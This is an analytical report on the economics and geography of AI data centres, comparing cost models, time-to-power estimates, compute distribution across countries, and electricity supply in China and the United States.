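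The model ranks the United Arab Emirates (UAE) first and the United States second, followed by Finland and Canada, which are close, and then India. Germany comes last. The order mostly follows the assumed time to power, which is 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. An extra year of delay in the United States would drop it to fifth, and a year less in India would lift it from fifth to second. The baseline leaves out the war with Iran and a proposed Indian tax holiday for foreign-owned data centres. If the tax holiday took effect on generous terms, India might also overtake the United States.

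Small gaps in the ranking shouldn't carry much weight. The model discounts by whole years, so moving chip purchases from December to January can make a delayed project look better. This is why a six-month delay costs $353 million, well over half the cost of a year-long delay.

The assumption of equal revenue matters even more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked it against what Google and Amazon charged in January 2026 for an older generation of Nvidia chips. Prices in most of the countries were within a 10% band, but in South Korea they were 23% higher. A 10% difference in revenue would change a site's value by about 17%, far more than the UAE's 3.5% lead over the United States. South Korea could rank much higher if its prices stayed that high and also applied to training.

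### Does the UAE have a cost advantage?

GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compares a 100-megawatt site in the UAE with one in the United States and finds similar total costs. Building construction is cheaper in the UAE, but energy is cheaper in the United States, which also has a more suitable natural environment and an established data-centre industry. GovAI calls the estimates provisional because nobody had yet built a data centre of that size in the UAE. The estimates also leave out differences in how long it takes to connect to the grid.

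Waiting time explains only part of the difference from the Carnegie results. At the rate implied by a three-month delay, the UAE's two-month lead is worth about $120 million, or a little over 1% of the site's value. The rest of its 3.5% lead presumably comes from taxes, other costs and rounding to whole years. A lead this small is compatible with GovAI's finding that costs are about the same.

If so, American companies must have other reasons to build in the Gulf. GovAI suggests subsidies, an expectation that costs will fall, business that the investment opens up, or insurance against delays at home. On GovAI's figures, energy in the UAE is no cheaper than in the United States, although people often describe cheap energy as the UAE's advantage.

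### Paying more for power to get it sooner

Behind-the-meter power usually costs more per kilowatt-hour than grid power, but companies can often get it sooner. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) compares the options at 4,317 locations in the continental United States. Its main example is a site with 100,000 H100 chips, which needs about 131 megawatts at peak.

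One cost model compares a grid connection, a private gas plant with diesel backup, and two kinds of solar farm with batteries. One kind of solar farm converts the panels' direct current to alternating current, and the other delivers direct current to the servers. Avoiding the conversion saves 18% on average. Every off-grid system had to meet the site's full demand at least 99% of the time, which makes solar expensive because the panels and batteries have to supply the site through the longest cloudy spell. Costs can differ almost threefold between two places with the same annual sunshine.

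Before counting delays, the grid is usually cheapest. Direct-current solar costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour in the Permian Basin of West Texas, for example, against 5.5 cents for grid power in Houston. Newkirk and colleagues then add the value of the computing that a company gives up while it waits:

speed-adjusted cost = (capital + operating costs + value of idle GPU-hours) ÷ energy delivered

The numerator and denominator are both discounted totals over the life of the project. Each idle GPU-hour counts as $2.40, the hourly price of renting an H100. With this adjustment, direct-current solar is cheapest at 85% of locations, mainly because it takes two years to build, compared with two and a half to five years for a grid connection and about four for gas. If gas plants took three years to build, solar would be cheapest at about 55% of locations and gas at 35%.

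Expensive power can be worth buying if it is available sooner, as a rough calculation for a single chip shows. At one kilowatt-hour per GPU-hour, paying 27 cents for solar power instead of 5.5 cents adds about $1,900 a year, or about $22,000 over 25 years at the 7% annual discount rate that Newkirk and colleagues use. A year of idle time costs $21,000, so solar is worth the extra money if it saves a little more than a year of waiting. The grid is still the better choice in East Texas because electricity there is cheap and a connection takes about three years, only one year longer than solar.

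This method gives a much higher cost of delay than the Carnegie model. A year's rent for 100,000 chips at $2.40 an hour is $2.1 billion, or about $1.6 billion per 100 megawatts, roughly three times the $543 million in the Carnegie results. Newkirk and colleagues treat the chips as if the company already had them and had no other use for them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume the company can buy them later, and note that chips usually arrive near the end of construction.

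A company with chips on order but no powered building loses closer to the $1.6 billion. If it has another site ready, it can send the chips there and lose much less, but the slow country loses the project in either case.

The results for solar also depend on some favourable assumptions. Newkirk and colleagues assume that land is easy to acquire and that suppliers can provide direct-current equipment at a scale that in some cases doesn't exist yet. They base their grid delays on power plants waiting to connect, but data centres may face different delays. But they also leave out the cost of grid upgrades, which makes the grid look cheaper than it is. Solar would beat the grid at the typical location as long as a GPU-hour was worth at least $1.61, so the result doesn't depend on the high rental prices of 2026.

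### Moving the computing to the power

*Moving bits instead of watts* (Qu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) finds much larger savings from location. Its model chooses among more than 4,000 regions to place the data-centre capacity that the world is expected to add by 2030, taking account of power grids, gas pipelines, water, land and fibre-optic cables. Data centres can move away from crowded grids as long as most of their users get an answer within 100 milliseconds. Under the paper's assumptions about cable and processing delays, this limit allows a distance of about 7,900 kilometres, far enough for a site in Norway to serve New York. The model keeps 5% of computing close to users for jobs such as controlling robots.

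In the slow-growth scenario, moving data centre capacity cuts construction costs from $17.70 to $9.60 per watt, or 46%. Across scenarios, construction costs fall by 44% to 47% and energy costs by 17% to 20%. More than 95% of the data centres that would otherwise still be waiting for a connection in 2030 could start running. Nearly all of the relocated capacity comes from the United States and Europe. Canada receives 47% of it in the slow-growth scenario, and the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula are other major destinations.

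These savings are roughly consistent with Lokshin's 12% to 20% once IT equipment is included. Qu and colleagues exclude chips, servers and networking hardware from construction costs. Breakdowns cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues put IT equipment at 70% to 80% of what a company spends on an AI data centre. If the $9.60 per watt is the other 20% to 30%, the equipment costs about $22 to $38 per watt, and the $8.10 saving is about 14% to 20% of the total cost at the more expensive site. The percentage is lower over the life of the building, because the owner has to replace the chips several times.

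The comparison also starts from an expensive alternative, since the $17.70 is the cost of building data centres with their own power supply near the crowded hubs, where land is expensive. Part of the saving comes from using sites where the grid has spare capacity, so the company doesn't need to build power stations. Lower energy costs save much less. In the example of the 1.5-kilowatt chip, cutting a price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour by 20% saves 3 cents per GPU-hour.

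Qu and colleagues do not model data security or energy security, so in Lokshin's terms their sovereignty premium is zero. They acknowledge that the plan depends on governments removing barriers to data flows and foreign data centres. They do exclude regions where the cost of capital exceeds the expected return, including parts of North Africa and Eastern Europe. Canada and Norway would do well under either model because they combine electric power with cheap finance and trusted institutions, but a modest premium among European buyers could remove the Arabian Peninsula's advantage.

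### Why the models disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from what the researchers chose to measure and how they treated time.

| Model | Places compared | What it measures | Treatment of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lokshin | 85 countries | Cost of compute, including chips | Limits on each country's capacity |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues | 10 countries | Value of a 100-megawatt site | Profits arrive later |
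| GovAI | United States and UAE | Cost of a 100-megawatt site | Grid connection time left out |
| Newkirk and colleagues | 4,317 American locations | Cost of energy, adjusted for speed | Idle GPU-hours count as lost |
| Qu and colleagues | Over 4,000 regions worldwide | Cost of buildings and energy, without chips | Capacity still unconnected in 2030 |

A country can look good in one row and poor in another without any contradiction. India has low construction costs, but its slow timelines put it behind the United States in the Carnegie ranking. The sources do conflict over trust, which Lokshin treats as decisive and Qu and colleagues set aside. The Carnegie price check doesn't settle this, because it covers ten countries where large cloud companies mostly already do business, and a premium would be clearest in the countries they avoid.

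Researchers calibrate these models with data and their own judgement, rather than estimating from past decisions how investors respond to each cost. A model that includes a penalty for distrust will show that distrust reduces exports, but it can't show that a company rejected a particular country for that reason. Kyrgyzstan's 5 megawatts are consistent with Lokshin's explanation, but a small grid or a lack of experienced builders could also explain them.

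The time estimates also involve a lot of judgement. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe them as subjective and have moderate-to-low confidence in those for sites outside the United States. Their estimate of 39 months for a grid-connected site in India relies mainly on two projects by one company, Colt.

A ranking of countries for one more data centre also cannot predict what happens if many developers choose the fastest country, because its queues get longer and its spare power runs out. Qu and colleagues account for some of this. When they assume faster growth in AI, Canada's share of relocated capacity falls from 47% to 29%.

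### An advantage in speed

These models suggest that the electricity advantage lies in speed rather than price, at least while computing is this profitable. By the Carnegie figures, a company would lose $543 million from a year's delay and $441 million from doubled electricity prices, so it could accept a price increase of a little over 120% to start a year sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume a US price of 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, which the company could let rise to about 17 cents. The host country could capture some of the difference through power prices or taxes, but less if another country could offer power just as quickly.

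The ability to build quickly is a less secure advantage than hydropower, because other countries can learn to build power lines and issue permits faster. It also loses value when queues shorten or computing becomes less profitable. A fall in GPU rental prices would shrink the reward for being early and make electricity costs more important again. Countries with very cheap power would then be more competitive than they are now, but a financing rate ten percentage points higher would still cost them 29 cents per GPU-hour.

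## Where AI data centres have been built

Companies have put most of the world's AI chips in the United States. By Epoch AI's count, American sites had about three-quarters of the computing performance of all known AI clusters in May 2025, and Chinese sites had 15%. Phillips-Robins and colleagues give China 14% and put the European Union below 5%. The Chinese figure is probably too low. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch AI's data, treats it as a lower bound because it covers only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

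Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate based on customs records and figures on domestic chip production, which doesn't require locating individual sites. It reports that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. All other countries account for about 18%, compared with about 10% in the 2025 figures. Some of that increase may be real, but customs records also include chips bound for small sites that a list of large clusters misses.

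Customs records can also conflict. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with smuggling. Anyone relying on the Malaysian records alone would conclude that the servers missing from them were still in Malaysia.

### Measuring a data centre from outside

Companies rarely publish how many chips a site contains. Epoch AI's researchers find sites through news stories, company announcements and sometimes luck. They then check satellite images for cooling units, backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. Permits also help, since backup diesel generators normally need an air-quality permit that lists their number and capacity.

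Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives away how much power a site can use. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each, and their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied. But at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

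To estimate a data centre's computing capacity from its power, researchers need to know which chips it contains. If the company hasn't disclosed this, they assume the site contains whatever chips its owner was buying about three months earlier. Estimates of where compute is located therefore depend partly on estimates of chip sales.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest operating site in November 2026 was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Four out of five of Epoch AI's estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of these three sites is uncertain, but the gap between them and sites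 elsewhere is much larger than the error. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe combined appeared to have less computing power than New Carlisle. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

Epoch AI's site database covers an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. It also includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States, to make its coverage more balanced. Adding up its sites by country would therefore give misleading national shares.

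### Planned sites and hidden chips

Some rankings put the UAE far ahead of China because they count planned sites as if they were running. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* (2025) ranks the UAE second in the world, with the equivalent of 23.1 million H100 chips, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a total of only 17.1 million for the whole world.

The error probably comes from counting planned clusters as if they had been built. Nearly all of the Emirati total comes from two entries in Epoch AI's 2025 list of clusters, one of 20 million H100-equivalents planned for 2030 and one of 2.5 million planned for 2029. The list describes their computing power as a very rough guess from the announced electricity capacity. South Korea comes fourth in the same ranking with 5.1 million, which is also the size of a single planned Korean cluster on Epoch AI's list.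 As of mid-2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues knew of no major AI chip concentration operating in South Korea.

Hidden chips lead to undercounts. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. The data could also omit secret government sites in any country, and small data centres are hard to find everywhere.

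### Google's quarter

Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than hosting. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone owns the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, mostly in chips it designs itself. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024.

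Google's quarter can't be added to any one country's hosting share, because the company operates data centres on several continents. It has committed $15 billion to India, where its chips would still count as American-owned. The company that uses the chips may also be different from the one that owns them. SpaceX's AI company owns the Colossus 1 data centre in Tennessee, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user. *Methodology* notes that such arrangements are often secret, so researchers may know a building's size to within a few per cent without knowing whose models it runs.

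Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the biggest American owners. This excludes smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate would raise the share to about 8%, and its highest estimate to about 12%. None of these figures includes computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Richardson and colleagues found that American companies operated 48% of data centre projects outside the United States, measured by value, but 56% of those with reported AI uses. In 26 countries, all of the investment that the researchers could link to an American or Chinese operator was American, and in eight it was all Chinese.

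### Compute North and Compute South

A country can host AI chips that are good enough to run models but too old to train competitive ones. Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, used this difference to divide countries into three groups. "Compute North" countries host chips suited to training, "Compute South" countries host chips more useful for running models, and "Compute Desert" countries host no public cloud AI compute.

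An October 2023 survey covered the websites and customer interfaces of six big cloud providers, three American and three Chinese. It recorded which of Nvidia's main AI chips were available in each cloud region, a cluster of connected data centres that customers can choose to use. It found 101 regions with such chips, in 30 countries (counting Hong Kong separately). Seventeen of the 30 countries offered the A100, released in 2020, or the H100, then the newest. The other 13, including Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Switzerland, had only the V100, released in 2017. Eight of the nine regions with H100s were in the United States, and the other was in the Netherlands.

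The census counted 27 regions with AI chips in China and 22 in the United States. This comparison illustrates the method's main weakness, which is that a region with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with a hundred thousand. The cloud companies would not disclose how many chips each region had, even in confidential interviews. The census also left out Google's own chips and private clusters such as Meta's.

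Export controls explain why China had mostly older chips, but not why Brazil or Switzerland did. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that new chips may reach American data centres first. Another possibility is that early demand was strongest in the United States and economies of scale then kept the chips there, much as in Goldfarb and Trefler's model of national industries.

The Oxford team later added three European providers and repeated the census. It found 132 regions with AI chips in 33 countries, 24 of which had training hardware, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The American total rose to 26 and the Chinese total fell to 22. The EU total rose from 11 to 27, although some of that increase may come from adding the European providers.

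More countries had joined the North, but the Desert had hardly shrunk. More than 150 countries still had no AI data centres of this kind, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The number of South American countries with AI compute may even have fallen. Argentina, Chile and Peru each had a region with V100s in 2023, but the later census found AI compute only in Brazil. The providers may have retired the old chips, or the later census may not have counted them.

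### Cheap power without data centres

Cheap electricity does not by itself determine where companies build data centres. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest producer in Lokshin's model, but it has only 5 megawatts of data centre capacity, about a two-hundredth of New Carlisle's. It also has almost no foreign investment in data centres, although such investment passed $310 billion worldwide in 2025. The largest recipients among developing countries are Malaysia, India and Brazil, which have mid-range costs.

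The 2023 cloud census gives a similar result for richer countries. Norway, Finland, Qatar and the UAE all have plenty of energy and had cloud regions, but none of those regions offered the Nvidia chips the census counted. China is an even bigger exception. It generates about two and a half times as much electricity as the United States but has received about a seventh as much AI compute since 2022, so electricity was not the scarce input there.

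Lokshin attributes the pattern to trust, finance and regulation. Demand could also explain much of it. India and Brazil have large home markets, and Malaysia borders Singapore, which had more regions with AI chips in 2023 than any country except China and the United States. There are only three main recipients, which is too few to separate these explanations using the investment figures.

The endowment prediction seems more accurate inside the United States. The biggest operating sites are in Indiana, Tennessee and Texas, and the biggest planned ones include sites in Wisconsin, New Mexico and Louisiana. None of these states is a traditional centre of the software industry. A company choosing between Indiana and California faces the same currency, the same federal law and similar financing costs, so land and available power can decide the location, whereas almost everything else also differs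 between Indiana and Kyrgyzstan. This suggests that an electricity endowment matters more once a country has met an investor's other conditions, though it doesn't prove that power drove the American choices, since state taxes and permitting rules vary too.

Several poorer countries are trying to meet them. Armenia is installing 50,000 GPUs as part of a $4 billion project, and OpenAI has proposed a $25 billion complex in Argentina. The Armenian project would be a useful test of Lokshin's argument if it found customers in rich countries.

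### Build times and grid queues

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated the American time to power at 24 months. They started with 20 sites whose start dates Epoch AI had recorded. Sites with their own power took an average of 13 months to begin operating, and sites that relied on the grid took 25. The team raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because queues are getting longer and Epoch AI may track unusually fast projects, and then averaged the two.

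The UAE has the shortest estimated time to power, at 22 months, but that figure relies heavily on a forecast for a single project, Stargate UAE. Epoch AI does not expect the project's first full phase to be finished until about January 2028, so the UAE has yet to show that it can build that fast at this scale.

| Place | Estimated time to power | Reported wait for a grid connection |
|---|---|---|
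| UAE | 22 months | – |
| United States | 24 months | 1–3 years |
| Northern Virginia | – | Up to 7 years |
| United Kingdom | 34 months | 5–7 years |
| South Korea | 40 months | – |
| Germany | 42 months | Up to 7 years |
| Netherlands | – | Up to 10 years |
| Spain | – | 3–5 years |
| Malaysia | – | Under 3 years |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues take the grid waits from the IEA and local reporting. These waits are often longer than the times to power because the times to power are based on the assumption that some sites generate their own electricity at first. They argue that without on-site generation, American timelines would look more like Germany's.

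Build times for individual projects vary even more than the national figures. OpenAI's Abilene site had its first 147 megawatts running after 13 months. Colt took six years from buying the land to opening a 100-megawatt data centre in Mumbai. A 720-megawatt project in Northumberland, in northern England, is expected to start operating in 2030 and reach full size in 2036.

Part of the wait is for equipment. Large transformers, which change the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances, take more than two years to arrive in North America and sometimes five, compared with one year before the pandemic. Some of the demand in the queues may not be real. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) describes "phantom data centers", projects for which developers request power without firm plans to build. Grid companies can't easily tell these from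 serious projects, so a long queue is a poor measure of how much computing a country will eventually host.

### Opposition in the United States

Many Americans don't want data centres nearby. They worry about electricity bills, pollution and losing their jobs to AI. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who want the United States to build faster, describe the opposition as a "genuine political groundswell". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on construction. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the moratorium is unlikely to take effect, but they accept that lawsuits and local resistance can delay a project for years.

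American developers can save a year or more by generating power on site instead of waiting for a grid connection, but this may increase opposition from neighbours because gas turbines emit carbon dioxide and nitrogen oxides. xAI ran turbines at Colossus 1 before it had formal air permits. Google is building a gas plant for a Texas data centre, and the plant could emit more carbon dioxide in a year than the city of San Francisco.

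The estimated 24 months leaves out most of this. It is counted from when a project has its main permits and a source of power, and it is for a reasonably favourable state such as Texas. It also excludes projects that town councils block, so the American figure could stay at 24 months even as fewer places accept data centres. The governments of China and the UAE have more power to push projects through, because China's can override local opposition and the UAE's can direct state-owned utilities.

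### Clusters and their causes

*Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) projects that North America, Western Europe and the Asia-Pacific will host more than 90% of AI data centre capacity. To try to explain why the centres cluster, Chen, Zhou and colleagues used a language model to search company reports, policy documents and news coverage from 2015 to 2025 for sites and the reasons for choosing them. They combined the results with forecasts of electricity use.

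That figure covers only six American companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and Apple), and a high share is hardly surprising because the three regions are so large. Fewer than ten American states and foreign countries together account for nearly two-thirds of the electricity the companies' data centres will need in 2030, which is a more informative result.

Chen and colleagues also calculate the ratio of each place's data-centre demand to its projected generating capacity, and treat a ratio above 0.25 as a sign of high stress. Ireland's ratio approaches 0.5 and Oregon's is above 0.25, while those of Texas, Japan and Australia stay below 0.10. On these projections, Ireland would host far more computing than its electricity supply could comfortably support. The forecasts assume that the companies' sites expand at rates of 15%, 25% or 35%, so the exact ratios are less reliable than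 the contrast between Ireland and Texas.

The paper names renewable energy, good networks, cool climates and stable policy as features shared by clusters. But its evidence on motives comes largely from texts by companies and journalists, and a company has reason to mention wind farms more often than tax breaks. Such texts can also describe an industry that does not exist yet. Chen and colleagues name Italy as one of the centres of the European cluster, while Phillips-Robins and colleagues list it among the countries with no major AI chip concentration known to be operating.

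Even accurate data on sites and their surroundings would leave it uncertain why the sites were chosen, because many locations reflect old decisions. Meta's Prometheus data centre began as a conventional facility in 2017 and switched to advanced AI work only in 2025, so Meta did not choose the location to suit today's AI models. The site's power is due to grow from 319 megawatts to more than 1,360 by late 2026.

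Existing data centres can also limit the power available for new ones. Frankfurt became a hub for cloud computing, and its many data centres have used up grid capacity that AI companies now want. Germany now has long queues for grid connections and few AI chips. The queues are partly a result of its earlier success in attracting data centres, which someone comparing countries today might miss.

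## Electricity supply in China and the United States

China generated about 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States in 2025. The evidence supports the conclusion that American companies often have to wait for power, while China has power to spare but too few advanced chips to use it. This is narrower than the claim, made by people in both countries, that the difference in generation will decide which of them leads in AI. OpenAI has warned the American government about an "electron gap", and Elon Musk expects China to end up with far more computing power than the rest of the world, partly because it is adding power stations so quickly. *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Tian and Wen, 2026) reports both views.

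### Generation, capacity and demand

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated, 2025 | 10,600 TWh | about 4,275 TWh |
| Growth in electricity demand, 2025 | 5.1% | 2% |
| Generating capacity added, 2025 | about 540 GW | 38 GW, plus 15 GW of batteries |
| Data-centre demand, 2025 | 117 TWh | 224 TWh |
| Data-centre demand, 2030 (forecast) | 277 TWh | 426 TWh |

The Chinese generation figure comes from Tian and Wen. China's statistics bureau reports a lower total of 9,716 terawatt-hours (TWh), according to Sxcoal's *China Dec power generation edges up 0.1% YoY, NBS* (2026). The American figure is calculated from an official forecast, reported in EconoTimes' *U.S. Power Generation Growth Set to Slow in 2027* (2026), that generation will rise 2.7% in 2026 to almost 4,390 TWh. China generates 2.3 to 2.5 times as much electricity as the United States, depending on which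 Chinese figure is used.

Capacity is the most that a country's power stations can produce at one moment. China's grew by 16.1% in 2025, or about 540 gigawatts (GW), to 3,890 GW, according to Xinhua's *Solar leads growth in China's power generation capacity* (2026). The figures for American additions come from *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026) by the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency. They count only large installations and leave out rooftop solar, so they slightly understate the American total. The data-centre figures are from the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), and the figures for growth in demand are from its *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*.

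China leads in total electricity generation but not in generation per person, which is about 7,500 kilowatt-hours in China and 12,500 in the United States. But endowment theory compares a country's inputs with each other, and AI combines electricity with chips. The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, so China has roughly 17 times as much electricity per unit of AI compute.

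The gap in new capacity is also less dramatic than it looks, because most of what China builds is solar and wind. These made up over 430 GW of the 2025 additions. They account for 47.3% of China's capacity but only 22% of its output, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). At that rate, the 430 GW should generate around 600 TWh a year, about what 70 GW of power stations would produce running non-stop. That is still about five times what all of China's data centres used in 2025.

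Estimates of data-centre demand vary a lot. The Energy Institute, an industry body, puts the world total for 2025 at 788 TWh, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* (2026). The IEA's figure is 485 TWh. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, gives 170 TWh for China in 2025 and cites official projections of about 800 TWh by 2030. One more year of wind and solar additions at the 2025 pace would supply about enough to meet even that increase.

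The IEA forecasts growth that is much easier to meet, with Chinese data centres using 160 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025. China's total electricity consumption grew by about three times that amount in 2025 alone, according to official figures in S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). In the United States, where demand had barely grown for two decades, data centres caused about half of the 2025 increase.

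Industrial electricity prices make little difference, as the cost models showed. Large users in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to the IEA. Even if electricity in western China were free, a chip drawing two kilowatts would cost only 12 cents an hour less to run there.

### Spare power

A grid needs enough power stations for the hour of highest demand, plus a reserve. PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and a dozen other states, holds auctions to pay power stations for being available when needed. Its auction for 2028/2029 secured 6,831 megawatts less than PJM's reliability requirement, according to a December 2026 report in EconoTimes. The shortfall is more than six times the power of the largest AI data centre now operating.

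China appears to have a lot of spare generating capacity. Its thermal capacity, which is mostly coal, grew by 6% in 2025 to just over 1,500 GW, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 5 February 2026* (2026). Yet Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) reports that Chinese fossil-fuel generation fell by 56 TWh, or 0.9%, the first decline since 2015. These figures imply that the thermal plants ran at a little under half of full output. Raising their output by one percentage point of capacity would produce about 130 TWh more a year, which exceeds the IEA's estimate of the electricity used by all of China's data centres.

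Not all of this idle capacity is available for AI. Some coal plants are kept for windless winter evenings, when wind and solar supply very little, and an annual average doesn't show how many plants are idle at those times. Using the idle capacity would also mean burning more coal.

China's spare generating capacity seems to have grown in 2026. By the end of October, total capacity was 10.9% higher than a year earlier, while power stations had run for an average of 2,406 hours since January, 214 fewer than in the same months of 2025, according to the business news service Yicai (2026). Part of that drop comes from the growing share of solar panels, which generate nothing at night. China aims to add 1,500 GW of capacity between 2026 and 2030, an average of 300 GW a year, which is well below what it added in 2025.

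American developers planned a record 86 GW of new capacity for 2026, but only 6.3 GW of it was gas, and 24 GW was batteries. Data centre operators want power at least 99.999% of the time, so new solar farms are useful to them only alongside storage or other power stations. Texas was due to get 40% of the new solar capacity and more than half of the batteries, but its grid is largely separate from those of its neighbours, so these additions would do little for a data centre in Virginia.

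### Chips and power as complements

Two inputs are complements if each is more useful with more of the other. Chips and electricity are an extreme case, because a chip without power does nothing and power without a chip does no computing. The amount of compute a country can use depends on whichever runs out first:

usable compute = work per chip × the smaller of (number of chips) and (available power ÷ power per chip)

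Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that in December 2025 OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts. That is about two kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, so a gigawatt can run about 500,000 of them.

A hypothetical country with one gigawatt of power and 300,000 chips that need 600 megawatts would gain no compute from doubling its power supply. A second country with one gigawatt and 800,000 of the same chips could run only 500,000 of them, so doubling its power supply would raise its compute by 60%. China in 2026 looks more like the first country and the United States more like the second, at least where its companies most want to build.

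### Using more power to make up for weaker chips

Suppose a weaker chip does a third of the work of a GB200 and draws two-thirds of the power, so it does half as much work per kilowatt-hour. These figures are invented, not estimates for a particular Chinese chip. Matching Abilene's 100,000 GB200s would take 300,000 of these chips and 400 megawatts. Chips a quarter as efficient as the GB200 would need 800 megawatts, and chips a tenth as efficient would need two gigawatts.

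In the first case, the additional 200 megawatts would amount to about 1.75 TWh a year, less than 0.02% of what China generates. Finding 200,000 more chips is much harder. Extra power can therefore compensate for inefficient chips, but not for a shortage of chips.

China generates 2.4 times as much electricity as the United States. If both countries used the same share of their electricity for AI, and China had as many chips as it could power, it could roughly match American computing even if its chips needed 2.4 times as much power for the same work. Chinese data centres also use more electricity on cooling and power conversion. The IEA puts this overhead at 47% of what the computing equipment uses, compared with 30% in the United States, which lowers the threshold to about 2.1. If Chinese chips needed five times as much power for the same work, China would have to devote more than twice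 as large a share of its electricity to AI as the United States. It could probably do that, since data centres use only about 1% of its electricity now, compared with 5% in the United States.

Using many weak chips also works better for answering users' requests than for training a large model. Requests from different users are independent, so a company can spread them over as many chips as it likes. Chips training one large model must keep exchanging results, and tripling their number means more networking equipment and more breakdowns.

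Li visited one attempt at this scale, the Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou, a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips. The *Global Times* was told there that the cluster could meet 5% to 10% of China's demand for tokens if it ran only inference. If that is right, one to two million such chips could meet all of China's demand. At two kilowatts per chip, as at Abilene, they would need 2 to 4 GW, a small fraction of the output of China's new wind and solar farms, which is equivalent to 70 GW of continuous supply. Demand for tokens is growing quickly, but it would have to grow many times over before electricity became the main obstacle.

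### China moves computing west

Most of China's internet users live in the east, while much of its spare land and cheap energy is in the west. In May 2021 the Chinese government set out a plan called Eastern Data, Western Computing. Under the plan, model training, data storage and other work that can tolerate a delay goes to western data centres, while services that need a fast response stay near their users.

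According to *The Race to Power AI* (2026), an article in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, building and running a data centre in western China costs 50% to 70% as much as in the east. These figures probably exclude chips, which cost about the same everywhere. If other costs make up 20% to 30% of the total, the overall saving is closer to 6% to 15%.

China also sends electricity from its western regions to the coast. By July 2026 it had 43 ultra-high-voltage lines, which lose less energy over long distances than ordinary ones, and its regions could exchange more than 380 GW, according to Li. A western wind farm can therefore supply either a nearby data centre or a factory on the coast. This is a strength of the national grid, as Li says, but it also means that western data centres have to compete with eastern customers for some of the power.

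Companies were still signing up for data centre projects in Inner Mongolia in August 2026, when the cities of Hohhot and Ulanqab agreed 13 projects worth about $20 billion at a conference. The firms involved included ByteDance's cloud business and the chip designer Cambricon. These agreements don't guarantee that the data centres will be built. The IEA reports that China's leaders, including its president, have warned against building too many data centres, and that developers have cancelled a large number of projects. It doesn't give the reasons for each cancellation, but a shortage of power seems unlikely to be one.

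### American companies build their own power stations

In the United States, developers facing long waits for grid connections have turned to on-site gas turbines. Amazon has been developing a data centre at GW Ranch in Texas with its own 7.65-gigawatt gas plant and no grid connection, according to media reports cited by Li. The IEA counts 5.6 GW of on-site gas capacity under construction for data centres, almost all of it in the United States, and more than 70 GW in development. Much of this may never be built. When the IEA checked satellite images of sites with 50 GW of planned capacity in February 2026, work had not begun on three-quarters of the capacity, and only about 5% was complete.

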